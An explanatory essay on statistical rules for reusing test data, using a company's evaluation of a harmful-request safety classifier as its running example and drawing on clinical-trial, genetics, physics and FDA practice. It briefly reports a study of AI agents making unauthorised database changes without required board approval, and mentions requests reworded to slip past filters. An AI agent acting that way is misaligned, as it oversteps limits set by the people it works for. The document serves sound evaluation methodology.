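The company also can't make its original 300 requests valid again by appointing a gatekeeper now. The engineers already know the exact number of misses and have read six of the requests, and the methods limit only what the engineers learn after protection begins.

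Protection also doesn't keep a set up to date. Both ease.ml tools assume that the population of cases stays the same, but people trying to get past a filter keep changing how they word their requests. Even a perfectly protected set from January would only measure how each version handles January's requests, and the company would need newer requests to measure how each version handles those that arrive in June.

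## When may a later stage count earlier data again?

Suppose the company collects 600 new harmful requests from the same source and runs the frozen classifier on them. It now has 900 different requests, unlike the analyst who counted every request twice. It would like to use all of them to decide about wider release, since it already paid experts to judge the first 300.

Medical researchers and geneticists have combined stages in this way for decades. They can count the earlier data again in a later stage because that stage adds new cases, and because they decide before the first result how to analyse the stages together and what risk of a false positive to accept.

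### Two looks at a growing sample

A clinical trial typically compares patients on a new treatment with patients on an older treatment or a placebo. Researchers usually call the difference significant if its p-value is at most 5%. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the treatment has no effect. Trials can take years, so researchers often want to check the results partway and stop early if the treatment clearly works. A trial with such planned checks has a group-sequential design.

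If researchers check halfway and at the end, and apply the 5% standard both times, a useless treatment will pass at least one check about 8.3% of the time. Two unrelated tests would give 9.75%. The figure is lower here because the final analysis includes the patients from the first half. If *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ are the standardised results from the two halves, the final result is

$$Z=\frac{Z_1+Z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

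and its correlation with *Z*₁ is about 0.71, so a lucky first half often produces a lucky final result too. With five equally spaced checks, the false-positive rate rises to about 14%.

Stricter limits bring the rate back to 5%. In 1977, Pocock proposed using the same limit at every check. In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming proposed starting with a very strict limit and relaxing it as the data accumulate. The limits below are for two equal halves and a test that looks for a difference in either direction.

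| Rule | p-value needed halfway | p-value needed at the end | False positives overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.05 | 0.05 | 8.3% |
| Pocock | 0.0294 | 0.0294 | 5% |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 0.0052 | 0.0480 | 5% |

Under O'Brien and Fleming's rule, a trial stops halfway only if the treatment looks outstanding, and the final test is almost as easy to pass as it would be without the early check. Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early but harder to pass the final test. A trial that ends with a p-value of 0.04 succeeds under O'Brien and Fleming's rule but fails under Pocock's, so researchers have to choose a rule before they see any results.

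Both rules assume a fixed number of evenly spaced checks. In 1983, Lan and DeMets made the timing more flexible by treating the 5% as a budget. Before the trial, researchers choose a function that gives the part of the budget they may have spent once a fraction *t* of the planned data is in. Two common choices, which imitate Pocock's rule and O'Brien and Fleming's, are

$$\alpha_{P}(t)=\alpha\ln\bigl(1+(e-1)t\bigr),\qquad \alpha_{OF}(t)=2-2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt t}\right)$$

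where *α* is the whole budget, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is 1.96 for a budget of 5%. A third of the way through, the Pocock version has released about 2.3 percentage points of the 5 and the O'Brien-Fleming version about 0.07. At each check, a statistician sets the limit so that the total chance of a false positive up to that point stays within the amount released. If a check happens a little late, the function gives the amount for the actual date. The guarantee fails if researchers move the check because of what they have seen.

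### Combining p-values from separate stages

With a combination test, researchers can also use the first result to decide how large the second stage should be. They calculate a p-value for each stage from that stage's cases alone, then combine the two p-values by a rule they fixed at the start. Fisher's rule is to multiply the two p-values and reject the hypothesis under test if the product is at most 0.0087.

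That number follows from how p-values behave when the hypothesis is true. Each is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and if the two are independent, the chance that their product is at most *c* is

$$P(p_1p_2\le c)=c+c\ln\frac1c$$

which equals 5% at *c* = 0.0087. The second p-value behaves in this way however many new cases the researchers decide to collect, so their decision cannot inflate the error rate.

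If the second stage merely replays the first, the two p-values are equal. The product is then the square of the first p-value, and it is at most 0.0087 whenever the first p-value is at most

$$\sqrt{0.0087}\approx0.093$$

So the test has a false-positive rate of about 9.3%, although the analyst reports 5%. The rate rises with more replays, reaching about 21% with ten runs of the same cases and Fisher's limit for ten stages.

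The company is testing the hypothesis that the true miss rate is 3.5% or more. Six misses in 300 requests give a p-value of 0.098, the chance of 6 or fewer misses if the true rate is exactly 3.5%. Replaying the same data once gives a product of 0.0095, just above Fisher's limit of 0.0087 for two stages. A second replay reduces the product to about 0.0009, below the limit of 0.0018 for three stages, so the classifier appears to meet the requirement even though the company has tested no new requests. If the company instead tested 600 new requests, it would need a second p-value of at most 0.0087/0.098, or about 0.089, which would allow up to 14 misses.

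If the system is repaired between the stages, the first p-value would concern the old version and the second the repaired one. A small product of the two p-values would then be evidence only that at least one of the versions meets the requirement. A company that wants to release the repaired version would therefore have to test it on the new requests alone.

### What geneticists gain and give up

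A genome-wide association study looks for places in human DNA, called markers, where people with a disease tend to differ from people without it. Testing hundreds of thousands of markers on thousands of people used to be very expensive, so many studies tested every marker on some of the people, then only the most promising ones on the rest.

The standard practice was to treat the second stage as a replication, so a marker counted only if it was significant in the second group alone. Skol and colleagues (2006), in *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis*, compared this with a joint analysis of both groups. Joint analysis almost always had more power to detect a real association, even though it needs a stricter significance level, and even when the effect size differed between the groups. They recommended it especially when at least 30% of the people are in the first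 stage and at least 1% of the markers go on to the second.

An example with invented but realistic numbers shows how large the gain can be. A study tests 300,000 markers on half its participants, follows up the best 1% on the other half, and accepts a 5% chance of reporting at least one false marker. One marker has a real effect, and testing it on all the participants together would give a standardised result of 6 on average.

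| Analysis | Standardised result the marker needs | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | 4.15 in the second group | 51% |
| Joint | 5.2 in both groups combined | 77% |

The replication analysis uses the first group only to decide which markers go forward, so it treats a marker that barely qualified the same as one with a very strong first result. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) explains that joint analysis also uses how significant each association was in the first stage. The paper describes these studies as a family of group-sequential tests, one for each marker, in which testing can stop after the first stage but a discovery cannot be declared at that point.

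In return, geneticists lose a second result that stands on its own. A marker with a standardised result of 6 in the first group would pass the joint test with only about 1.4 in the second (a p-value of about 8%). If a laboratory error produced that 6, the second group might do little to expose it. So after a joint analysis finds a marker, geneticists still need to replicate the result in a separate study of other people.

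### Evidence that can be multiplied

Group-sequential and combination tests require researchers to plan the number of stages, or at least how to combine them, while e-values let researchers continue testing for as long as they like. An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis. It is never negative, and it averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and keeps reinvesting everything in fair bets. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Researchers who reject the hypothesis once the e-value reaches 20 therefore have a false-positive rate of at most 5%, however often they look.

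The likelihood ratio of a 2% miss rate to a 3.5% miss rate is an e-value, and for the company's first 300 requests it is about 3.2. Each new request the classifier flags multiplies this by 0.98/0.965, or about 1.016, and each miss multiplies it by 0.02/0.035, or about 0.57. If the classifier misses 12 of 600 new requests, that batch multiplies the e-value by about 10.5, bringing it to about 34.

The multiplication is valid because each new factor still averages at most 1, whatever the earlier results were. Replaying the deterministic classifier can give only one result, so its factor is fixed and can't be more than 1. An analyst who instead multiplied by 3.2 for every run would reach 34 after running the same 300 requests three times.

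*Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) applies the same principle to world models, which are programs that predict how a system will develop under a series of actions. Its e-values use the random choice of actions in an experiment, such as when to shine light on a group of cells. Where the experiment chose no actions at random, the e-value is exactly 1.

The study by Xu and colleagues also shows why a large e-value from used data may count for less than a smaller one from fresh data. Their preregistered analysis failed badly on cells known to respond to light. The natural logarithm of the e-value was −9,576, and rejection needs about 3. They then used synthetic data to choose a different statistic, which gave +349 on the same cells, and they called this result exploratory. They registered the new statistic before applying it to a recording that nobody involved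 had opened. They based their confirmation on that recording, although its e-value was smaller, at about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ (a logarithm of about 23).

The company also has to choose its bet before it sees the results. If it had bet on a miss rate of 1% instead of 2%, the original 300 requests would have given an e-value of about 1.0, which is no evidence. It may change the bet for later requests based on earlier results, because it still doesn't know how the classifier will do on them. This flexibility makes the test stricter. With the bet on 2%, the e-value reaches 20 after 900 requests only if the classifier has missed 18 or fewer, whereas an ordinary test planned for 900 requests allows 22.

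### What clinical trials must fix in advance

Drug regulators have written much of this into guidance. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is the American edition of a draft from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. It covers trials with "prospectively planned modifications" based on interim results, and the protocol must describe the possible changes before the trial starts. It does not cover changes proposed after an unexpected interim result.

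Before the trial, the sponsor (usually the drug's manufacturer) has to specify and justify:

- how many interim analyses there will be, and when
- what may change as a result
- the statistical methods for the interim results and for the final analysis
- the rule that is expected to guide the decision
- how the sponsor will protect the trial from the effects of people knowing interim results.

Controlling false positives also requires a fixed rule for stopping early or for combining the stages. According to the draft, the false-positive rate can more than double if researchers change the sample size based on the estimated effect and then analyse the data as if they hadn't.

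The draft recommends non-binding rules for stopping a trial for futility, that is, because the treatment is unlikely to succeed. Researchers may then continue a trial that meets the stopping rule without raising the false-positive rate, because that rate was calculated as if the trial would never stop for futility. This flexibility matters for safety tests, where a company may want to withdraw a product for reasons it did not foresee.

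The sponsor also has to plan for biased estimates. A trial that stops early for success tends to stop when chance has made the results look better than the true performance. Suppose the company allowed release after 300 requests with 4 or fewer misses. A classifier with a true miss rate of 2% would have an average measured rate of only 1.1% when it passed at that point. The decision to release could be sound even though the published miss rate was far too low. Statistical methods can reduce this bias, and FDA expects sponsors to plan their use.

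Interim results can also leak through the decisions based on them. Someone who knows the rule for changing the sample size can work back from the new size to the estimated effect. One remedy in the draft is to allow only a few possible sizes, so that each fits a wide range of results. An independent committee usually reviews the interim data, and the sponsor does not see them. At the company, staff who know the classifier is one miss short may become stricter about which new requests count as harmful. This is a greater danger than engineers altering the frozen classifier.

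The ICH E20 draft isn't yet binding. The guideline that ICH adopted in final form in June 2026 was a different one, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, and ICH's next assembly is in November. Until ICH completes E20, existing regional guidance remains valid. In the United States, this is an FDA guidance that came out five and a half years before the ICH draft, according to *ICH E20 "Adaptive Designs For Clinical Trials" and FDA Guidance* (2025).

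### A plan for the first 300 requests

The simplest plan would have used the first stage only to decide whether to continue. Before testing anything, the company could have written:

- "We will test the frozen classifier on 300 harmful requests and then on 600 more from the same source. After the first 300 we may stop, but we will not approve wider release. We will approve it if the classifier misses at most 22 of the 900. If we change the classifier, we will start again with new requests."

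A classifier with a true miss rate of 3.5% would pass about 4.6% of the time, and one with a true miss rate of 2% about 86% of the time. The first look needs no adjustment because nobody can approve wider release at that point.

The other methods would also have worked if the company had chosen one in advance. The table shows the company's position under each method after 6 misses in the first 300. The last column assumes a true miss rate of 2%. The two error-spending rows use the functions given earlier, with exact binomial probabilities.

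| Plan | Misses in the first 300 that allow immediate release | Misses allowed in the next 600, after 6 in the first 300 | Chance of passing from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test, no early release | None | 16 | 90% |
| Error spending, O'Brien-Fleming type | 0–1 | 16 | 90% |
| Error spending, Pocock type | 0–4 | 15 | 85% |
| Fisher's combination test | 0–3 | 14 | 77% |
| Test on the 600 new requests alone | None | 13 | 68% |
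| E-value with a bet on 2% | 0–2 | 12 | 58% |

The e-value row understates that method, since the company could keep adding requests after the 900th.

The company's real plan, by contrast, would have approved wider release after 5 misses in 300. The first look alone therefore had a 4.8% chance of a false pass, out of the 5% allowed. If the company now adds a joint test with a limit of 22 misses in 900, the chance of a false pass at one look or the other is about 8.1%.

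The company also knows that it is starting from a fairly good result. After 6 misses in the first 300 requests, a classifier with a true miss rate of 3.5% has a 16% chance of missing no more than 16 of the next 600. The planned joint test carries the same 16% risk after 6 misses, but this is offset by worse first results, after which an unsafe classifier has almost no chance of passing. Without a plan, nobody can say what the company would have done after those worse results. If it would have collected more requests only after a near miss, they no longer offset the 16% risk.

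The company can still run the test on the 600 new requests alone. Regardless of the result on the first 300, a classifier with a true miss rate of 3.5% has only a 4.1% chance of missing 13 or fewer of the 600. But the classifier has now had two chances to pass, and at that miss rate it would pass at least one of them about 8.6% of the time. The company therefore needs to report the first attempt alongside the second.

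Even a planned joint test makes sense only if the two batches measure the same thing. *Evidence-to-Decision (E2D)* (Pan, 2026) lists questions for cancer researchers who want to add patients to an early study, including whether the new patients are similar enough to the first group, whether the treatment context or assessment methods have changed, and whether researchers can reasonably interpret the old and new data together. The company has to ask whether harmful requests have changed since the first batch, and whether the same experts judged both batches by the same standard. If the later requests are harder, the combined miss rate describes a mix of requests that no longer occurs.

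A pass on the joint test would be one result from 900 requests. If the classifier missed 6 of the first 300 and 16 of the next 600, its 22 misses would exactly meet the planned limit, but the new batch alone would have a p-value of 16%, which is weak evidence that the miss rate is below 3.5%. Independent confirmation would require 13 or fewer misses in the new batch. The company could write both limits into the plan, using the joint test to decide on release and claiming independent confirmation only if the classifier also passes on the new requests alone.

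## How do staged studies keep fresh data fresh?

The 600 new requests can confirm the miss rate only if they are still fresh when the company runs the test. An engineer could easily spoil them by borrowing a few to debug the production version, as could a labeller who mentions an unusual disguise to a colleague improving the classifier. Researchers who work in stages therefore decide in advance who may use which cases and what they will do if a run goes wrong.

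### Separate sets and a frozen plan

A staged protocol usually divides the cases into a development set, a selection set and a confirmation set. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether a language model, when explaining its answer, draws on the computation that produced that answer. Eftekharizadeh built each measurement method on the development set, used the selection set to settle the remaining choices, such as where in the model to intervene, and analysed the confirmation set once.

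A hash of each item's identity determined which set it went into. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a text or file. The same input always gives the same code, but the codes look random, so nobody can steer the easy items into the confirmation set. Two rewordings of one request have different hashes and can end up in different sets, so a company that splits its requests this way should give each family of rewordings one label and hash the label instead.

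During development, researchers may replace a method that doesn't work, as Eftekharizadeh did. The study's rules forbid this once there is a result from the confirmation set, because a researcher who keeps trying methods until one passes is searching for a method rather than confirming that one works.

Before opening the confirmation set, the team freezes everything that could affect the result. Jha (2026), in *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, tested a way of repairing a language model that had had most of its parts removed to save memory. Jha listed the settings, random seeds, test problems and decision rule in one file, along with hashes of the code, models and server software. The test program recalculated the hashes at startup and stopped if any had changed. Under the decision rule, the repaired model would "lead" only if it solved at least 2 percentage points more problems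 than the baseline and the 95% interval for the difference lay entirely above zero. If the interval included zero, the result would be inconclusive, however large the difference.

The company's frozen file would hold the classifier's parameters and threshold, the code that prepares the text, the instructions for judging whether a request is harmful, and the limit of 13 misses in 600.

A criterion frozen in words can still allow more than one calculation. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested AI agents that can change records in a simulated business database, and counted how often they did damage, such as making a change without the board approval it needed. One frozen criterion required the "pooled" chance that a single test run looks clean, on tasks where the model sometimes does damage, to exceed 0.5. Weighting every pair of model and task equally gave 0.575, which met the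 criterion, but weighting the pairs by their number of damaging runs gave 0.494, which did not. Khurdi reported both results and kept 0.575 as the main figure. Including the analysis code in the plan would have left only one reading.

### One run, and then the set is spent

Morris Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, applied the strictest rule for a confirmation set, which is to use it for only one round of testing. The study tested AI agents that answer business questions by querying a database. Some questions had a correct answer, while others required the agent to ask for clarification or refuse. Lee divided 400 tasks into 240 for development, 80 for validation and 80 for the final test, keeping each family of similar tasks in a single set. The plan also specified when the paper could use the word "outperforms". Lee then ran six systems once each on the test tasks and declared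 that the set could no longer be used as fresh data.

Lee's agent handled 53.7% of the test tasks correctly, compared with 30.0% for a larger model that received the questions directly. One part of the agent, which decided when to decline a question or pass it to a larger model, had helped on the validation set, but the agent scored higher on the test set without it (56.2%). Lee would have liked to try a different threshold, which might have worked better, but the rule didn't allow a second run, so Lee reported the component as a failure. The rule also prevented Lee from giving the larger model the same rules and checks as the agent, which would have shown how much of the agent's lead came from them.

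Lee had used the validation set seven times during development. The agent scored 73.8% there and 20 points lower on the test set. The drop probably reflects harder test tasks rather than reuse, because the larger model also dropped by 17.5 points, although it contained none of the parts that Lee had tuned.

A one-run rule stops test results from influencing the system, but it can't undo what people have already learned from the test set. Shortly before the test, Lee found five phrases in the agent's handwritten list of synonyms that matched 16 questions in the test set and none in the other sets. Those 16 were the test set's only ambiguous questions, so the phrases could only have come from there. Lee removed them, but acknowledged that the same knowledge might have shaped other decisions. Lee therefore reports the result as a single frozen evaluation with disclosed prior exposure, and does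 not claim clean confirmation.

A disappointing result tests whether researchers will keep to a one-run rule. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to use a language model's internal activity to identify a path the model could have taken through a symbolic puzzle but did not. On a sealed test set of 293 pairs of puzzles, the method was right on 2.0% of pairs, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice was right on 19.5%. Sion reported that the method had missed its criterion and labelled the first follow-up exploratory. The follow-up was still useful because it revealed a design flaw that meant knowing the chosen path could give away the other one.

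### A record of every contact

Morris Lee found the five phrases by chance while looking into disagreements about labels. To avoid relying on chance, a team can keep an exposure log that records every time a person or program opens the confirmation set, what information they got, and what they could still change afterwards.

Jeonghoon Lee (2026) had to reconstruct such a history in *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems*. The study used simulated recurrent networks, which retain information by feeding their state back into themselves. Each random draw produced a different network, and Lee tested whether training would find the way of writing information into it that theory predicted to be best. The prediction held in a first study on 16 draws, but Lee had already run those draws on a smaller scale during development and looked at summaries of the results.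 A later run had overwritten the detailed outputs from one of the development runs. Lee therefore called this first study a pre-specified validation and did not claim that the data had been unseen.

For a second study, Lee chose 16 new draws, compared their random seeds with those of all the earlier draws, and found no overlap. Lee used only these records, not a trial run, to confirm that the draws were unused, so nobody could keep or reject a draw because of how well it did.

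### When a run fails

The first run on the new draws failed. One validity check had to show that it could detect a reused seed, but its programmer had written that self-test only for the original draws. It could never raise an alarm on the new ones, so the study's rules made all 32 results invalid. The software discarded invalid results before saving them, so the run left no data.

Jeonghoon Lee repaired the check, tested the repair only on draws from the earlier study, and decided before rerunning that a second invalid run would end the attempt. The second run was valid, and the prediction held in all 16 draws. Nobody had seen any results from the failed run, so those results could not have influenced the repair. Readers still have to trust that the record is correct and no results survived.

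Khurdi's rule was stricter. If anyone fixed the test software after a held-out model had run, that model would lose its held-out status, and that part of the study would have to start again with a new model. Khurdi had named a reserve in advance. The rule guards against a problem in the repair loop, because someone who has seen the results can choose which faults to look for. Fresh data can also be new models rather than new test questions. Khurdi designed 20 tasks with the help of four development models, used the same tasks throughout, and kept three other models for confirmation. The results are evidence about new models on those tasks, but little evidence about new tasks.

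Studies also have to follow their rules for failed runs. Khurdi's plan called for a rerun if more than 20% of a model's runs on a task ended in errors. Two combinations of held-out model and task exceeded this limit, at 56% and 37.5%, and Khurdi kept both. Keeping them worked against the paper's argument, since leaving them out would have raised the figure from 0.575 to 0.625. Khurdi disclosed all of this, but still made the choice after seeing the data.

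Adding exclusion rules after seeing some of the data raises the same difficulty. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) studied whether language models improve their answers by revising them. They started with three rules for admitting results to the analysis. After auditing the first batch, they added a fourth, about how reliably software could extract the answers. They state that this late addition is a limitation of every analysis based on the admitted results.

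The company could write its own rules in a few lines, and set aside a second batch of requests as a reserve.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The test program crashes before anyone sees an output | Repair it, check the repair on the original 300 requests, and run the 600 again |
| It crashes after someone has seen outputs | Treat the 600 as used and turn to the reserve set |
| A second run is also invalid | End the attempt without a result |
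| The classifier misses 14 or more | Record a failure, and keep the reserve set for a repaired classifier |
| The classifier misses 13 or fewer | Record a pass and retire the set |

The second row is deliberately strict. If the classifier stays frozen, a rerun on the same requests might well be sound, but the company would have to argue that the outputs didn't influence the repair.

A retired test set can still supply training data. Jha tested one earlier repair on a set of 124 problems. The repaired model solved 68 and the unrepaired model solved 74, even though the repair had looked helpful in development. Jha then moved the damaged model's answers to those problems into the training data for the next method.

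### A gate before the final test

Jha's main study confirmed its result in two steps. Each layer of the original model had 256 "experts", small networks that the model uses a few at a time. Jha kept only 64 per layer, and the smaller model often repeated itself until it reached its length limit. Jha's method added small trained corrections to the remaining experts and restored two of the removed experts in each layer.

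During development, Jha noticed that rerunning the same model solved stuck problems about as often as the new method did. So Jha gave both the repaired model and the baseline up to three tries at each problem. The repaired model solved 101 of 120 development problems, and the baseline solved 88. This was weak evidence, because Jha had used those same problems to choose the method.

| Step | Problems | Advantage of the repaired model (points) | 95% interval |
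|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 120 | +10.8 | 3.3 to 18.3 |
| Gate | 64, run twice | +6.2 | 0.8 to 13.3 |
| Final test | 130 | +9.2 | 3.1 to 15.4 |

After freezing everything, Jha ran the gate. Any positive average difference would allow the final test to go ahead, so a method with no real advantage would have passed nearly half the time, and the gate couldn't confirm much by itself. But it could spare Jha an expensive final test of a method that had stopped working, without using the other 130 problems. The two runs covered the same 64 problems, so Jha averaged the results for each problem before calculating the interval, to avoid counting them as 128 separate problems.

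In the final test, the repaired model solved 116 of 130 problems (89.2%) and the baseline solved 104 (80.0%), which met the frozen rule for a lead. The gate needed no correction because success could not be declared there. The advantage shrank between development and the gate, as expected after selection, then grew in the final test. The intervals are wide enough that these changes may be chance.

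The final test is good evidence that the method helps this model on this kind of programming problem. It can't show whether the corrections or the two restored experts made the difference, because Jha tested them together. The problems were public before the model's release, so the model may have been trained on some of them, and the 89.2% may be too high. The comparison is still protected from selection, because Jha's choices didn't depend on these problems.

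### What hashes, locks and custodians prove

Most of these rules depend on people following them. Teams use technical and organisational safeguards to make cheating or carelessness harder, but each covers only part of the problem.

| Safeguard | What it can establish | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The tested file is the same as the recorded one | Whether the team had already tested it, or had recorded several versions |
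| Outside timestamp | The plan existed by a certain date | Whether anyone had seen the data by then |
| Encryption | Nobody could read the file without the key | Who used the key, and who had read the cases earlier |
| Exposure log | Who used the official route to the data, and when | Private copies and conversations |
| Outside custodian | The developers could not run the test alone | The custodian's care and independence |

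A timestamp is most reliable when someone other than the author supplies it. Git, which most software teams use to record changes, lets authors set the date of an entry, while a public registry assigns the date itself.

Encrypting the labels works when a test set mixes harmful and harmless cases. Developers can run their system on the cases and hand over the outputs for whoever holds the key to score. Encrypting the labels wouldn't protect the company's set, because every label in it is "harmful", so the company would have to encrypt the requests instead. Even with a mixed set, an engineer who can read the cases can often guess the labels.

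Safeguards for fresh data also depend on when they are applied. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) ran four studies of the prompts, settings and answer-reading software around a language model. They recorded the hash and time of each freeze and kept an exposure log. In the fourth study, however, they hadn't recorded one group of hashes before the first call on the replication data, so they reported all of that study's results as descriptive, even though they had registered the plan with the Open Science Framework, a public registry.

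Fresh data protect a result from selection but don't reveal a fault in the test itself, so the team still has to inspect what the system receives. Xu and Chen started with an apparent improvement that had held up when replicated on a second portion of the data. Audits later found that the software had been sending the model the correct answer to every question. The replication missed this because it used the same software. Xu and Chen then planted faults one at a time, and the replication reproduced the distortion in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate.

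### Blind analysis in physics

Physicists faced these problems long before anyone evaluated language models. In early searches for merging stars, researchers at LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, set aside 600 seconds out of every 6,370, or about 9% of the data, as a "playground". They tuned their search software on the playground and excluded it when they calculated limits on how often such mergers happen.

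The researchers spread the playground evenly over the whole observing period because a detector's noise changes from day to day. If they had tuned on the first 9% of the data, they would have fitted the software to the conditions of the first few weeks. The company's traffic changes too, so the company should draw its development requests from the whole collection period and keep the rest closed.

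In a blind analysis, physicists can work with the real data but can't see the answer until they have fixed their method. Some teams hide the data in the region where a signal would appear. In the Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, which measures the magnetism of a short-lived particle, the main clock's frequency was shifted by a secret amount. Only two people outside the collaboration knew the number, and they kept it in sealed envelopes. Until the physicists learned the number in 2021, they could finish and check the whole analysis without knowing whether their result agreed with theory.

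LIGO also tested its methods with false signals. In September 2010 a small team secretly added one to the data, and the rest of the collaboration spent about six months analysing it before learning that it was artificial. The exercise checked the equipment, the software and the people together, which fresh data alone cannot do.

The company can apply the principle to its labels by having its experts judge every request before the classifier runs, or at least without seeing the classifier's output.

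### The price of a fresh confirmation

The company wants to show that the miss rate is below 3.5%. Suppose the true rate is 2%, and it wants an 80% chance of passing while keeping the risk of a false pass at 5%. The usual normal approximation gives the number of fresh harmful requests:

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.035\times0.965}+0.842\sqrt{0.02\times0.98}}{0.035-0.02}\right)^2\approx 780$$

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. The square roots measure how much a single result varies at each miss rate, and the denominator is the gap the test has to detect. Using exact probabilities gives about the same sample size.

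| Fresh harmful requests | Misses allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | 18% |
| 300 | 5 | 44% |
| 600 | 13 | 68% |
| 800 | 19 | 81% |
| 1,100 | 28 | 91% |

The first row shows the smallest test that a classifier can pass. If it misses none of 85 requests, the upper limit on its miss rate is just under 3.5%. But a classifier with a true miss rate of 2% would fail this test more than four times out of five.

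The number of requests needed depends heavily on the true rate, which the company doesn't know. By the same formula, it would need about 240 requests if the true rate were 1%, but about 1,900 if it were 2.5%. A team that plans for 2% because the first test gave 2.0% is relying on an estimate that may be too low by chance. With 800 requests, a classifier whose true rate is 2.5% would pass less than half the time.

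Testing a repaired version on the reserve set gives an unsafe product a second chance to pass. To keep the total risk of passing one at 5%, the company could allow 2.5% for each test, which raises the size of each set to about 1,020 requests.

Finding that many may be the hardest part. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, experts would have to read about 800,000 random requests to collect 800 harmful ones. Collecting them only from requests the classifier has already flagged would leave out every harmful request it misses. Rewordings of old requests can't make up the shortfall either.

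A company with too few fresh cases can save them for confirmation and use old requests, rewordings and artificial examples for development. It can also plan a joint test of both stages before seeing the first result, as described earlier. Or it can make the weaker claim that the miss rate is below 5%, which takes only about 250 requests to show under the same assumptions. But if 3.5% is the level that matters for safety, a shortage of data isn't a reason to relax it. The company would do better to keep the release small while it collects more.

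A staged study can also run the smaller test and report that it was weak. With 600 requests, a classifier with a true rate of 2% fails about a third of the time, so a failure wouldn't prove the classifier unsafe. Khurdi had decided in advance that the figure for clean-looking runs would need at least eight model-task pairs in which the model did damage, but the held-out models supplied only five. Khurdi could have reached eight by adding weaker models, which do damage on more tasks, but declined to choose models for that purpose and reported the figure, 0.575, as descriptive rather than confirmed.

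## What do regulators and AI evaluators require when test data are reused?

Khurdi, Jha and Morris Lee set their own rules for reusing test data. A medical device manufacturer must also satisfy a regulator, and an outside evaluator must convince readers who never saw the test. Most of the rules they work under are non-binding recommendations. Medical regulators have addressed reuse most directly, while the guidance for AI evaluators is mainly about setting test data aside in the first place.

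### Reusing medical images

FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) covers software that marks possible tumours and other abnormalities on scans for a doctor to check. Reuse of test cases was already an issue when the agency drafted an earlier version in 2009. FDA revised that draft after comments, partly to clarify its advice on test data, according to Medtech Insight's *US FDA explains clinical study, pre-market requirements for computer-assisted detection devices*.

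The FDA encourages manufacturers to test new or modified algorithms on newly acquired cases. It discourages repeated use of old ones, because an algorithm can become tuned to them even if nobody intends it. A manufacturer that still wants to reuse cases should demonstrate that this doesn't bias the results unreasonably. The FDA recommends that it:

- draw the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time
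- retire images from outdated equipment or methods
- use each case only a small, fixed number of times
- keep the data behind a firewall, so that people outside the assessment team, especially developers, see only summary results
- log every access, including who had it, the test conditions and the summary results.

The firewall does the same job as a gatekeeper, and the log is a permanent version of the exposure logs used in some single studies. The random draw adds protection by limiting how many requests two tests share. Suppose the company had a database of 1,500 harmful requests and drew 300 for each test. Two tests would share about 60 requests on average. If the engineers learned which six requests the classifier had missed in the first test and wrote a rule for each, only about one of the six would appear in the second test, whereas all six would appear if both tests used the same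 fixed set.

The draw also makes the second test more informative about an unchanged classifier. The sampling errors of the two results would have a correlation of about 0.2, compared with 1 in an exact replay. Most of the second result would be new evidence, but it would not be fully independent confirmation because the two tests share some requests.

The fewer times a manufacturer can use each case, the more new cases it has to find. If the company allowed each request to appear in two tests, it would need 150 new requests for every test of 300, instead of 300. The FDA lets the manufacturer choose the limit and gives no formula for the bias that remains.

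The records have to show that no training cases got into the test set, that the manufacturer finalized the algorithm before testing it, and how often the manufacturer had used the same cases to test other algorithms. They should include results that the manufacturer never reported to the FDA. Otherwise, a manufacturer could test ten versions, submit the best one and present its score as the result of a single test.

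### Comparing old cases with new ones

A manufacturer that reuses cases should also report separate results for reused and previously unused cases. The FDA says comparing the two should help show whether the manufacturer has tuned the algorithm to the reused cases, although it notes that smaller groups give wider confidence intervals.

Suppose the company tests a repaired classifier on 300 reused requests and 300 new ones. If it misses 2 of the old requests and 10 of the new ones, tuning is a plausible explanation. With no tuning and no difference in difficulty, two or fewer of the 12 misses would fall among the old requests about 2% of the time. If it misses 5 old requests and 8 new ones, the corresponding chance of five or fewer is about 29%. The engineers might have tuned the classifier slightly, or the split might be due to chance.

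The comparison can therefore reveal heavy tuning, but a small gap doesn't rule out tuning to the reused half. To confirm independently that the miss rate is below 3.5%, the company would have to use only the new half and allow at most 5 misses there.

When a manufacturer compares a new detection device with one already on sale, the FDA recommends testing both on the same dataset if possible. The manufacturer can often get the new device onto the market by showing that it is as safe and effective as the existing one. If the new device finds more abnormalities without raising more false alarms, the manufacturer may not need a new clinical study. A manufacturer updating its own product can run both versions on new cases, so the comparison doesn't require old data.

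Equal scores aren't enough for this comparison either, so the FDA recommends comparing the marks each device makes. Two devices with similar detection and false-alarm rates may mark different structures in an image. Similarly, the company's two versions each missed six requests but disagreed on four.

Doctors can also remember test cases. In clinical studies of detection software, they often read the same scans with and without the software's help. In its companion guidance on those studies, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between the readings and asks manufacturers to train the doctors on other cases.

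*Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), a joint statement by the American, Canadian and British regulators (FDA, Health Canada and MHRA), sets out the more general principle that training and test sets should be "appropriately independent of one another". It states that developers should consider patients, clinical sites and data acquisition methods as possible sources of dependence. For example, two scans of the same patient belong in the same set.

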